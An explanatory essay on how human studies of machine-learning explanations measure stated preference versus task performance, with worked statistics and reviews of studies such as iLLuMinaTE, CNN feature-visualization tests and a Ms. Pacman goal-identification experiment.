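# Preference versus performance in human studies of machine-learning explanations

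## What can a study of explanations measure?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that has learned from past examples how to turn an input, such as a chest X-ray or a loan application, into an output, such as a category or a number. Many models are too complicated for a person to follow step by step, so researchers in explainable AI build tools that produce explanations. An explanation here is information shown to a person about why a model gave an output or how it behaves in general.

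Whether an explanation is good depends partly on people, so some researchers test explanations on them. They show participants a model's outputs with one explanation or another and record an opinion, a choice, a guess or a decision. The quantity they use to compare the explanations is the study's outcome. Researchers have many possible outcomes to choose from, and *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) summarises a review that counted 30 components in evaluations of this kind. The choice matters because the same explanations sometimes rank differently depending on the outcome.

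### Kinds of explanation

Feature importance is one of a few common forms of explanation. It lists parts of the input ("features"), each with a number showing how far it pushed the output up or down. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates LIME, a well-known tool for producing such lists, with a model that diagnoses flu. For one patient, LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. To get the numbers, LIME makes many copies of the input with some parts missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The numbers therefore describe how the model behaves for inputs similar to this patient's, and may be wrong for another patient.

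Heatmaps, or saliency maps, apply the same idea to images by highlighting the regions that most affected the output. A similar example is another case that resembles the one being explained and got the same output. A counterfactual is a change to the input that would have changed the output, or a real case that is close to this one but got a different output. A decision tree is a branching series of simple questions that ends in an output. Larger trees can be much harder to read, and Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* that it is hard to imagine anyone finding 5,000 nodes as easy to read as five. Free text is an explanation in ordinary sentences, which the model itself may write. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether a language model's explanations of its own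 answers help people predict what it will do.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible an explanation looks to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed.

### An invented example: pricing apartments

Suppose a model prices apartments. (The model and all its numbers are made up.) For an apartment of 80 square metres with two bathrooms, ten minutes' walk from the subway, its output is $650,000. Explanation A is a fluent sentence: "This apartment commands a strong price thanks to its generous floor area and second bathroom, although the walk to the subway holds it back a little." Explanation B is a table of feature contributions:

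| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting price | $200,000 |
| Floor area: 80 m² at $5,000 each | +$400,000 |
| Second bathroom | +$90,000 |
| Walk to subway: 10 minutes at −$4,000 each | −$40,000 |
| Model's price | $650,000 |

Researchers could ask participants which of two explanations they prefer. This measures stated preference, which is what people say they like, trust or would use again. Participants can express it by choosing, ranking or rating, and none of their answers can be wrong.

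Or they could show two new apartments, both five minutes from the subway, and ask which one the model prices higher. One has 90 square metres and one bathroom; the other has 75 square metres and two bathrooms. The model's prices are $630,000 and $645,000, so the smaller apartment is the right answer. A reader of B can work this out. A reader of A knows that space and bathrooms both raise the price, but not which matters more here. The outcome is selection accuracy, the share of trials in which a person picks the correct option from a fixed set with the help of an explanation. With two options, guessing gets about half of the trials right.

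Or they could ask the person to guess what price the model gives the smaller apartment. Prediction error is the distance between the person's guess and the model's actual output. Someone who guesses $720,000 without any explanation is off by $75,000. If the guess with B is $660,000, the error is $15,000, and the change in prediction error is $15,000 − $75,000 = −$60,000. A negative number is an improvement. In a real study, the two errors would be averages over many guesses, often from separate groups of people, because someone's first guess would influence their second guess of the same price. If the model's output is a yes or no, prediction error is the share of wrong guesses.

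Selection accuracy and prediction error both measure performance, or how well people do at a task with a checkable answer, but what kind of performance they measure depends on what researchers check the answer against. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), participants looked at explanations from a bird-classifying model and picked a species, and the researchers scored each pick against both the bird's true species and the species the model had predicted. When the model is mistaken, someone who knows birds can score well against the true species and badly against the model's prediction. Only the comparison with the model's output measures simulatability, which is how well a person can predict what the model will output. The same distinction applies in the apartment example, where researchers could ask which apartment the model prices higher or which one sold for more.

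*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments similar to the apartment example, in which 3,800 people in all priced New York apartments with a model's help. In the first, 1,250 participants saw the same apartments, each with eight features. Four groups also saw the same model prices, but the model was presented differently to each group. It used either two features or all eight, and its inner workings were either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. Participants with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the sale price. The first guess was used to measure prediction error. The final estimate was used to measure decision performance, which is how good people's decisions are when they have the model's advice and its explanation. The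 researchers also looked separately at whether people corrected the model's worst mistakes. This was useful because the presentation that made the model easiest to predict did not make its mistakes easiest to catch.

### Useful to whom, for what, and compared with what?

It makes little sense to call an explanation "useful" and leave it there. The word needs a user, a task and a comparison.

The value of an explanation depends on who uses it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation does not change the expected score of an ideal reasoner who sees the model's input and output and knows exactly how both relate to the truth. The explanation is a function of that input and output, so it contains no information about the truth that she lacks. An explanation can only help someone who fails to get everything out of the raw information. Everyone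 does, but in different ways. Users also have different goals. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) contrasts a doctor diagnosing one patient with an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race.

The task matters just as much. Guo and colleagues use the example of a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores something in between, say 0.5. With a score of 0.5, the physician should order the biopsy whenever she thinks disease is more likely than not. An explanation that correctly raises her confidence in disease from 60% to 80% therefore doesn't change her decision, while one that raises it from 45% to 55% does, even though the shift is half as large.

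A person might want an explanation to help her predict the model, catch its errors, choose between two models, or make a better decision of her own. The company that runs the model may mostly want users to accept it. Ribeiro and colleagues covered several of these purposes in one paper. For choosing between models, they showed crowd workers explanations from two text classifiers and asked which would do better in the real world. One classifier scored better on the standard test (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on fresh web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). For catching errors, they deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it. After they also saw which image regions it relied on, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow or background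 as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanation helped by making people less willing to accept the model, so a researcher who measured acceptance would have counted it as a failure.

Experts seem to agree that the qualities an explanation needs depend on its purpose. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 experts to rate how much twelve qualities of an explanation matter for various purposes. Completeness, meaning that the explanation covers everything the model uses, ranked last for supporting a decision and third for auditing a model. These ratings are opinions about what would help rather than measurements of what did. Still, if the purpose matters, it is hard to know what participants are judging when researchers ask which explanation is "better" without naming a goal, a practice that Liao and colleagues criticise.

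What a study can measure also depends on its comparison group. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), one group saw the model's predictions with no explanation, while other groups also saw counterfactuals. Only the counterfactuals that gave a range of values, rather than a single point, improved understanding significantly over the group without explanations. Comparing the explanations only with each other would not have shown whether the weaker ones helped at all. The husky study had no group without explanations. The same students answered the same questions twice, so a second look at the photographs may account for some of the change (probably not most of it, given how many mentioned the snow). A stricter control is a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but no useful information. At the other extreme, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate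 Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found papers that compared their own explanation with one containing grammatical errors or logical flaws.

### Validity

Researchers cannot observe understanding or usefulness directly, so they use a proxy, such as a rating or a guess. The proxy is valid if it tracks what they intend it to measure.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate the problem with simpler examples. A researcher who uses income to measure socioeconomic status leaves out wealth, education and occupation. Even measurements of height can be biased. Both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, men more often and by more, so the errors don't cancel out however many profiles one collects. Ratings of explanations could have the same problem. If people rate fluent explanations too highly, a larger sample will only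 give a more precise average that is still too high.

Performance measures, too, can be valid for one conclusion and not for another, even within a single experiment. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people charts of a quantity over time, with highlights marking the stretch behind a simulated AI's decision, and had them guess whether the AI would label each chart A or B. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback and then did 20 without. The researchers used accuracy on the second 20 as a proxy for understanding. In an exploratory analysis, some participants who predicted the labels well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. Their accuracy is good evidence that they could predict the AI's labels on charts like these, but weaker evidence that they understood the AI.

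Face validity is the least demanding kind of validity, requiring only that a question appear to measure what it should. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) gives the example of asking people how smart they are compared with the average person. The question appears to measure self-perceived intelligence, but nobody would use it in place of an intelligence test. "Did you understand the explanation?" is the same sort of question. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) notes that very few studies of human-computer interaction check whether a question actually measures the property it is supposed to.

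*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out two further terms that apply to the study as a whole. Internal validity is whether what the researchers varied caused the difference they saw. If estate agents read explanation B and students read explanation A, the agents may guess better just because they know the market. External validity is how far the result carries over to other people, tasks and settings. A fair test of A and B on crowd workers doesn't establish what would help a surveyor, let alone a doctor.

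### Tests with people and without

Much of the vocabulary for sorting these studies comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that the field relied largely on researchers knowing a good explanation when they saw one, and proposed dividing tests into three types.

Application-grounded tests have real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measure whether they do it better. Human-grounded tests give people, often laypeople, a proxy task, which is a simpler stand-in for the real one. Functionally-grounded tests involve no people; researchers score the explanation by a formula, such as how few features it uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought functionally-grounded tests were most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the kind of model or explanation works. Their general rule was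 that the claim should match the test, so researchers who claim to help doctors should test with doctors or in a setting close to that. They left open which simplified tasks keep what matters about the real one.

Only a minority of papers on explainable AI report a test with people. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on the subject, of which 128, or 0.7%, reported one. That figure is surely too low, because their search covered only titles and abstracts and would have missed user studies mentioned only later in a paper. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated with users. That is probably the better guide for work of that standing.

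All three questions about the apartments belong to the human-grounded category. Doshi-Velez and Kim list both choosing the better of two explanations and predicting the model's output as examples of this type of test. They sort studies by who takes part and how real the task is, so the researcher still chooses whether to ask for a preference or a prediction. They hint at how much weight they give preferences by calling the choice between explanations a "basic face-validity test made quantitative".

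## What does it show that people prefer an explanation?

Researchers can measure stated preference simply by asking people, but how strong the preference appears depends on the wording of the question and the options offered.

### Choosing and ranking

In a forced choice, a participant sees two explanations and picks one. Suppose 20 people each choose once between explanations A and B of an apartment's price, and 15 pick A. If everyone were picking at random, the probability of 15 or more people picking A would be

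(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 1,048,576 = 2.1%.

The numbers in brackets count the ways exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 people could pick A, and 1,048,576 (2 to the power of 20) is the total number of ways 20 people can answer. An equally lopsided result in favour of B would have been just as surprising, so researchers usually double the figure, to 4.1%. This calculation is called the binomial test. By the common 5% standard, at least 15 of the 20 people must pick the same option to rule out random picking, since 14 gives 11.5%.

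The test treats every choice as independent. If four people choose five times each, 15 choices of A might only mean that three of them like A and one doesn't. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, collected around 400 choices from each of 30 people, and so compared the results person by person. They were testing software that learns which explanations of a Sudoku move someone finds easiest to follow. Participants could also say they had no preference, so the percentages depend on whether those answers are counted. Once the software had learned from 30 choices, people picked its explanation 70.7% of the time and the shortest explanation 10.8% of the time. Leaving out the no-preference answers raises the 70.7% to 87%.

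Researchers with more than two explanations can show people various pairs and combine the results with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each explanation a strength, s, and assumes that the probability of someone preferring A to B is

s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose people prefer A to B in 20 of 30 choices, B to C in 20 of 30, and A to C in 24 of 30. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly, because 4 ÷ (4 + 2) and 2 ÷ (2 + 1) are both two-thirds, and 4 ÷ (4 + 1) is 80%. Real results usually don't fit exactly, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Researchers can then estimate the result for a pair that nobody compared. The model assumes a single order of merit, so no strengths will fit if most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

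Ranking yields more data per participant, because one ranking of six explanations contains fifteen pairwise choices. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, report a survey of 698 people who each read about one automated decision, such as a refused loan, and ranked six styles of explanation. Moving one style up a ranking pushes another down, so the ranks that one person gives aren't independent. The researchers therefore used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works on the difference between two styles' ranks within each person. Overall, people preferred the explanation that listed every cause. For the refused loan, however, they preferred a counterfactual and a comparison with someone who got the loan, so a preference measured in one setting may not hold in another. A ranking also doesn't show whether people thought the top-ranked explanation was good.

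### Ratings and questionnaires

Ratings can show that people dislike every explanation they see. Participants usually rate a statement, such as "This explanation is useful", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers often compare average ratings, which treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Researchers who doubt that the steps are equal use tests that depend only on the order of the ratings. Having the same people rate both explanations also helps, because some people give everything high ratings. If one person gives explanation A a 5 and explanation B a 4, and another gives them a 3 and a 2, both prefer A by one point, even though the second person rated A lower than the first person rated B.

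Some researchers ask a yes-or-no question after every trial, such as whether the participant wants more explanations of this kind, and compare the share of yeses. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) used this measure in a driving simulator. One method of choosing explanations got more yeses than another during the trials but seemed to get lower ratings afterwards.

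A satisfaction questionnaire combines several ratings into one score. The best known in this field is probably the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and Litman published in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They define satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the system. Participants rate eight statements from 1 to 5, slightly shortened here:

- I understand how the system works.
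- The explanation is satisfying.
- It has enough detail.
- It seems complete.
- It tells me how to use the system.
- It is useful to my goals.
- It shows me how accurate the system is.
- It lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to.

Researchers still use the scale, for instance in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), which has all eight statements with small changes of wording.

### Liking, trust and felt understanding

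These eight statements cover several different feelings, and researchers often lump such feelings together. At least five are worth separating:

| Feeling | Example, for the apartment model |
|---|---|
| Liking | I like this explanation better than the other one. |
| Trust | I can rely on this model's prices. |
| Felt understanding | I understand how the model sets prices. |
| Perceived helpfulness | The explanation helped me value the apartment. |
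| Intention to use | I would use this model again. |

Suppose an explanation reveals that the model ignores fire damage. A buyer may like the explanation, feel that she understands the model and find this very helpful, but trust the model less and decide not to use it again because of what she learned. Averaging her five answers would give a middling score that describes none of them. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) makes the related point that an explanation should raise trust only where the trust is justified.

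Questionnaire labels are unreliable guides to what the questionnaires measure. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) presents seven statements that nearly match Hoffman's as an "explainability scale", so the same answers would count as satisfaction in one paper and explainability in another. Hoffman and his co-authors found similar overlaps in their review of trust questionnaires. One of these, by Madsen and Gregor, includes statements about understanding the system and about feeling a sense of loss if it became unavailable. Another questionnaire measures how predictable a system feels to people, which is different from testing whether they can predict it.

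People's ratings of an explanation's different qualities often go together. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people who rated an explanation low on satisfaction tended to rate it low on trust and completeness too. Good explanations may be good in several ways at once, or people may form one overall impression and repeat it in answer to every question. We can't tell which from the ratings alone.

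### What makes a questionnaire reliable and valid?

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results. One check is to ask the same people again later. Another is to see whether people answer related questions in similar ways, which researchers usually summarise with a number called Cronbach's alpha. If a questionnaire has k questions, all with the same spread of answers, and the average correlation between them is r, then

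alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Eight questions with an average correlation of 0.4 have an alpha of 0.84. On the same assumptions, a single question has a reliability of only 0.4, because no other answers average out a slip or a misreading. Hoffman and his co-authors report an alpha of 0.86 for their scale.

Low reliability can also make two feelings look more distinct than they are. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), the alphas for participants' trust and distrust scores were 0.729 and 0.684. With scores that noisy, even exact opposites would have a correlation of only about −0.71 (the negative square root of 0.729 × 0.684). The observed correlation of −0.6 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that distrust is more than a lack of trust.

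Reliability isn't enough, since people can be consistent about the wrong thing. *Validity in Psychological Tests*, a course text, calls reliability necessary but not sufficient for validity and notes that researchers often offer no other evidence. Hoffman and his co-authors offered more by asking 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each proposed statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. On a scale from −1 to 1, average agreement that the statements belonged was 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among people with PhDs, against a recommended minimum of 0.50. They also dropped the only negative statement, about irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. All the remaining statements are favourable, so someone who agrees with everything gets a perfect score.

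Next, eight volunteers rated good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large gap but, with so few people, not statistically significant at the 5% level. Eight five-point statements can total at most 40, so the volunteers presumably used a different version of the scale. The researchers concluded that the scale is valid, which seems too strong, because the bad explanations were sparse and partly wrong, and none of the explanations concerned a machine-learning model. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, add that the scale was not designed for untrained users, who make up most participants in this field.

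Still, that is more checking than many questionnaires get, and a question that a researcher makes up shortly before the study may get none. If the study asks only one question, once, the researcher also can't tell how much of the answer is noise. A single question can be fine for something narrow, such as which of two explanations a person would rather read, if the researcher has tried it out and doesn't read more into the answer.

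### The case for asking

There are still good reasons to measure preference. An explanation can't help people who refuse to read it, and people who find a system unpleasant may stop using it if they have the choice. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, attributes the limited use of AI in classrooms to unexplained decisions and the distrust that follows. This is a plausible diagnosis rather than a measurement, and people who say they would use a system may not actually use it. Even so, designers should want to know if most participants say they would avoid an explanation.

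Preference also reflects the effort and irritation an explanation causes, which accuracy doesn't measure. Two explanations might lead to equally good answers even though one causes much more of both. Response time measures some of the effort but none of the irritation. When Ahn and Alikhani's participants gave reasons for their rankings, the word they used most often to praise an explanation was "easy".

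Sudoku suits studies of preference particularly well. Every explanation that Foschini and colleagues generated was a valid proof that a certain number belongs in a certain cell, so participants only had to judge how easy it was to follow. Readers can judge that well, sometimes better than a formula can. In one example, the shorter explanation used four filled-in cells and three rules of the puzzle, while the longer used eight cells and one rule. The researchers considered the longer one easier to understand, although it would have ranked second by number of parts.

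Finally, preferences are quick and easy to collect. Foschini and colleagues' participants took 45 to 90 minutes to make about 400 choices, or about 7 to 14 seconds each. Researchers don't have to work out correct answers or train participants for a task, and they can use the recorded choices to build software that predicts more of them. Silva and colleagues' 2022 paper points out that thoroughly evaluating every model in every setting would be prohibitively expensive. It makes sense to use preferences to narrow a long list of designs before running a harder test.

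### A study with preference as its main outcome

Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024; conference proceedings 2025) used preference to test *iLLuMinaTE*, a system that writes feedback for students on online courses. One model predicts whether a student will pass, and a standard tool such as LIME lists the behaviour behind the prediction. A language model then turns that list into advice, following instructions drawn from theories of how people explain things to each other.

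The researchers recruited 114 university students and asked them to imagine taking three online courses. The students saw four explanations at a time, each with a short text and a graph. Three came from iLLuMinaTE, and the fourth was a baseline that put the standard tool's output in a fixed template. The students picked a favourite and rated all four for usefulness, trustworthiness, actionability, completeness and conciseness. They preferred an iLLuMinaTE explanation 89.52% of the time. One version of iLLuMinaTE averaged 4.18 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.59 for the baselines.

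The 89.52% is less decisive than it sounds, because three of the four options were iLLuMinaTE explanations, so a student choosing at random would have picked one 75% of the time. Chance is still a very unlikely explanation for the result, even counting only one choice per student. To estimate what would have happened with two options, one can extend the Bradley-Terry model so that the probability of picking each option is its share of the total strength. If the baseline has a strength of 1 and each iLLuMinaTE explanation has a strength of s, then 3s ÷ (3s + 1) = 0.8952, which makes s about 2.85. With two options, students would pick iLLuMinaTE 2.85 ÷ 3.85, or 74%, of the time. This assumes that they weighed four separate explanations. If they first decided which style they liked and then chose among three similar texts, the two-option figure would be closer to 90%.

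The students clearly preferred iLLuMinaTE's feedback to these baselines, but it is harder to say why. One baseline text begins "This student is predicted to pass the course" and lists features with names like "StdTimeBetweenSessions". The iLLuMinaTE texts address the student as "you" and end with a plan for the coming weeks. The graphs also differ. Students may have been responding to the theories of explanation, but they may just as well have liked the friendlier wording or the plan. A baseline rewritten by the same language model in the same tone, without the theories, would have helped to separate these possibilities. One iLLuMinaTE version came close to this, with a generic instruction to reason step by step, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the theory-based versions.

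The result supports using iLLuMinaTE's style of feedback over the templates if the aim is for students to welcome it, but it doesn't establish that students would learn more. The researchers asked each student to choose a study action, such as attempting more problems, based on the explanation they preferred. They then increased the matching behaviour in simulated students' records and used a model to predict the effect. Predicted performance improved by 13.5% to 20.7%, depending on the underlying tool, but no real student changed how they studied. A student could also have chosen to attempt more problems without reading any explanation.

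### What a preference can't establish

A preference can't show that an explanation is faithful, because participants normally have no way to check. Swamy and colleagues deliberately withheld the students' real results and the models' exact accuracy to avoid biasing the ratings. In her thesis, Swamy also reports that standard explanation tools systematically disagree about the same students and models, so they can't all be fully accurate. Yet students' preferences among iLLuMinaTE versions depended little on which of these tools the versions used.

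People without access to the model judge its explanations by what they already believe. Of Ahn and Alikhani's 698 participants, 135 justified their ranking by citing particular facts in the explanation as important or irrelevant. One person wrote about the loan, "Income matters." It is sensible for a bank to consider income, but the bank's model may have used something else.

Preferring an explanation also does not show that a person understood it. Even people who say they understood it may change their minds when they have to apply it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites an earlier experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test of it.

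An experiment by Shymanski and colleagues shows why liking an explanation is weak evidence that it helps people do a task better. They had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US Social Security, the state pension, in ten invented cases. Everyone saw the right answer after each case. One group also got a useful explanation, a second got a placebic one that added no new information, and a third got none. All three groups then did ten more cases without help. The useful explanations led to significantly smaller errors than the placebic ones. Compared with no explanation, they led to significantly larger bonuses for accuracy, but the difference in errors narrowly missed significance. Participants rated the useful and placebic explanations as equally satisfying. With 63 people in each group, the study could have missed a small difference in satisfaction, but the ratings alone would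 have given a researcher no reason to choose the useful explanation.

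## What does it show that people pick the right answer?

Researchers can give people multiple-choice questions and count the right answers, instead of asking whether an explanation helped. Participants need no technical vocabulary, and researchers know in advance what score to expect from guessing. Researchers can also give the same questions to people who see a heatmap and people who read a sentence. But accuracy depends on the options as well as the explanation, and people can pick the right answer for reasons that have little to do with understanding the model.

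### Picking an image

Some of the most careful selection experiments concern the units of convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common type of image classifier. A unit is a small part of the network that computes a number, its activation, from the image. One unit might have a high activation for stripes and another for dogs' faces. To find out what a unit detects, researchers often use feature visualization, in which a computer starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step until the unit's activation is as high as possible.

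In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether synthetic feature visualizations help people predict what activates a unit in a neural network. Participants saw example images that gave a unit a very high or very low activation, then picked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Ten people were right 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, which had been included only as a baseline. They also answered faster with the photographs. Without any examples, they did little better than chance (50%). A second experiment with 23 people found a larger gap, 91% with photographs against 72% with synthetic images, and people who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't.

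People clearly learned more from the photographs than from the synthetic pictures, at least for this task. But the researchers deliberately made the task easy by taking the two options from opposite extremes of the unit's range, because they wanted to measure the best that people could do.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) first ran the easy version on nine image models with crowd workers, who got about 80% right with photographs as examples. For two of the models, the researchers then kept the examples but drew the options from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. The units that people had found easiest did not reliably have the highest accuracy on the harder version. The high scores therefore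 show that people could recognise a unit's most extreme inputs, but they are much weaker evidence that people knew how it behaves on ordinary photographs. Comparing selection accuracies across studies is also risky, since researchers can raise or lower them by choosing different wrong answers.

### Picking an agent's goal

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning), Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people work out what an agent is trying to do. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman. One got rewards for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth got a penalty for every moment it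 stayed alive, so it learned to die quickly.

The researchers showed 100 people a game screen with an explanation of one agent's behaviour and asked which of the four goals it had. Everyone answered four questions with each of these explanations:

- a video of the agent playing from a similar moment in its training
- a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards it expected over the next 40 time steps
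- a sentence describing its next action
- a heatmap of the parts of the screen that most influenced that action.

People picked the right goal 53.0% of the time with the videos and 34.9% with the forecasts. With four options, someone guessing would get 25%, so these figures overstate how often people knew the answer. The usual correction for guessing is

(p − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k),

where p is selection accuracy and k is the number of options. It assumes that people know the answer in some share of trials, c, and pick at random in the rest, so that p = c + (1 − c) ÷ k. Solving for c gives the formula. For the videos, (0.530 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 is about 0.37, and for the forecasts the result is about 0.13. A score of 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means always right.

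After each set of questions, participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in their answers, how easy it had been to identify the goal and how well they had understood it from the explanation:

| Explanation | Right answers | Corrected for guessing | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 0.37 | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 0.13 | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
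| Next action | 28.7% | 0.05 | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heatmap | 22.5% | −0.03 | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The ratings identified the best explanation but not the second best. Participants rated the forecasts lowest on all three questions and felt they had understood the next-action sentences almost as well as the videos. But when they said they were very confident in an answer based on a next-action sentence, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

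The forecasts' second place is less impressive than it looks, however, because one goal was easier to identify than the rest. Only the agent that had learned to die expected negative rewards, so a minus sign revealed its goal, which people identified 50.5% of the time. For the other three goals they averaged (4 × 34.9 − 50.5) ÷ 3, or about 30%, which is only 0.06 after correction. The minus sign was real information about the agent, so the forecast did help with that goal. But if the researchers had chosen four goals with positive rewards, the forecast might have done no better than the next-action sentence. People also confused similar goals when they watched the videos. They often mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that ate energy pills and ghosts, and identified its goal correctly only 40.5% of the time.

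The correction works only if people either know the answer or guess blindly, which is rarely the case. Someone who can always rule out two of the four goals, and then guesses between the other two, will get 50% right on average. Her corrected score will be 0.33, although she never knows the answer. People can also be consistently wrong. With the heatmaps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals, and Towers and colleagues take this as a sign that people systematically misread the heatmaps. That is possible, but if everyone had guessed at random, the same thing would have happened about a third of the time (0.75 to the power of 4 is 0.32).

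### Picking a model

Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to pick which of two text classifiers would do better in the real world, and their test inspired several others. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) argued in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that such tests can be too easy. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by its believability rather than its logic. For example, if no animals can fly, and birds are animals, it follows that no birds can fly. People reject this argument more often than the same argument about cats. Similarly, people may pick the model whose explanation fits their own idea of how to do the task.

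The researchers used three models that answered questions about short Wikipedia passages. One was good and another was mediocre, scoring about 20 points lower on a standard measure. They had trained the third to follow the silly rule of finding the last word of the question in the passage and giving that as the answer. Participants saw the same question and passage twice, each time with the words that mattered most to a different model highlighted, and chose which model they thought would do better in practice. Some saw highlights from gradients, a simple method that measures how sensitive the answer is to each word. Others saw highlights from integrated gradients, a more elaborate version that adds up this sensitivity as the input changes from a neutral one to the real one.

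When people chose between the good model and the silly one, they were right 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. The difference wasn't statistically significant. When they chose between the good model and the mediocre one, they were right 85% of the time with gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

The easy comparison had hidden this difference through a ceiling effect, in which nearly everyone gets nearly everything right and there is little room for one explanation to beat another. A researcher who had run only that comparison would have found both methods excellent and might have favoured the one that turned out to be nearly useless for the harder choice. Very hard questions also hide differences, because people then score close to chance whichever explanation they see. A small trial run can show whether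 the difficulty is about right.

These models are small and old by today's standards, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The participants' comments still suggest that they were judging whether the highlights made sense to them. When asked how the worse model would fail in the harder comparison, about half of those who saw integrated gradients complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% of those who saw gradients. González and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients may have been the more faithful of the two methods, and that an expert might have made better use of it.

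### Succeeding by plausibility alone

The more recent *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether talking to a chatbot helps people understand explanations of image classifiers. It used three classifiers that were right 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5% of the time on a standard test. Sixty participants saw five images that all three had classified identically, with an explanation from each classifier, and had to pick the classifier that would do best on new images. Because the classifiers agreed on the five images, participants had only the explanations to judge by.

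One group then discussed an explanation with a chatbot the researchers had built for the purpose, another used a standard chatbot, and a third spent 15 minutes reading about the explanation on their own. Afterwards everyone repeated the test. Averaged over four explanation methods, selection accuracy rose from 46% to 67% with the purpose-built chatbot, from 46% to 54% with the standard one, and from 45% to 47% with reading.

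The researchers picked images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, meaning that the highlights covered the object's distinctive features and avoided irrelevant ones. They did this so that people who understood the explanations could find the right answer.

People could pick the right answer without understanding much. Suppose that, for an image of a zebra, the best classifier's heatmap covers the stripes and the head, the middling one's covers the stripes and some grass, and the worst one's covers mostly grass. A participant who knows what a zebra looks like, and that bright areas are supposed to matter, will pick the best classifier. She doesn't need to know how the heatmaps were made or whether they are faithful. If the researchers had drawn all three by hand, she would have made the same choice and been marked correct.

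A participant who always picks the classifier with the most plausible heatmap scores 100% because the researchers selected images for which that rule works. On a random sample of images, the best classifier might have the most plausible heatmap only half the time, and the same participant would then score 50%.

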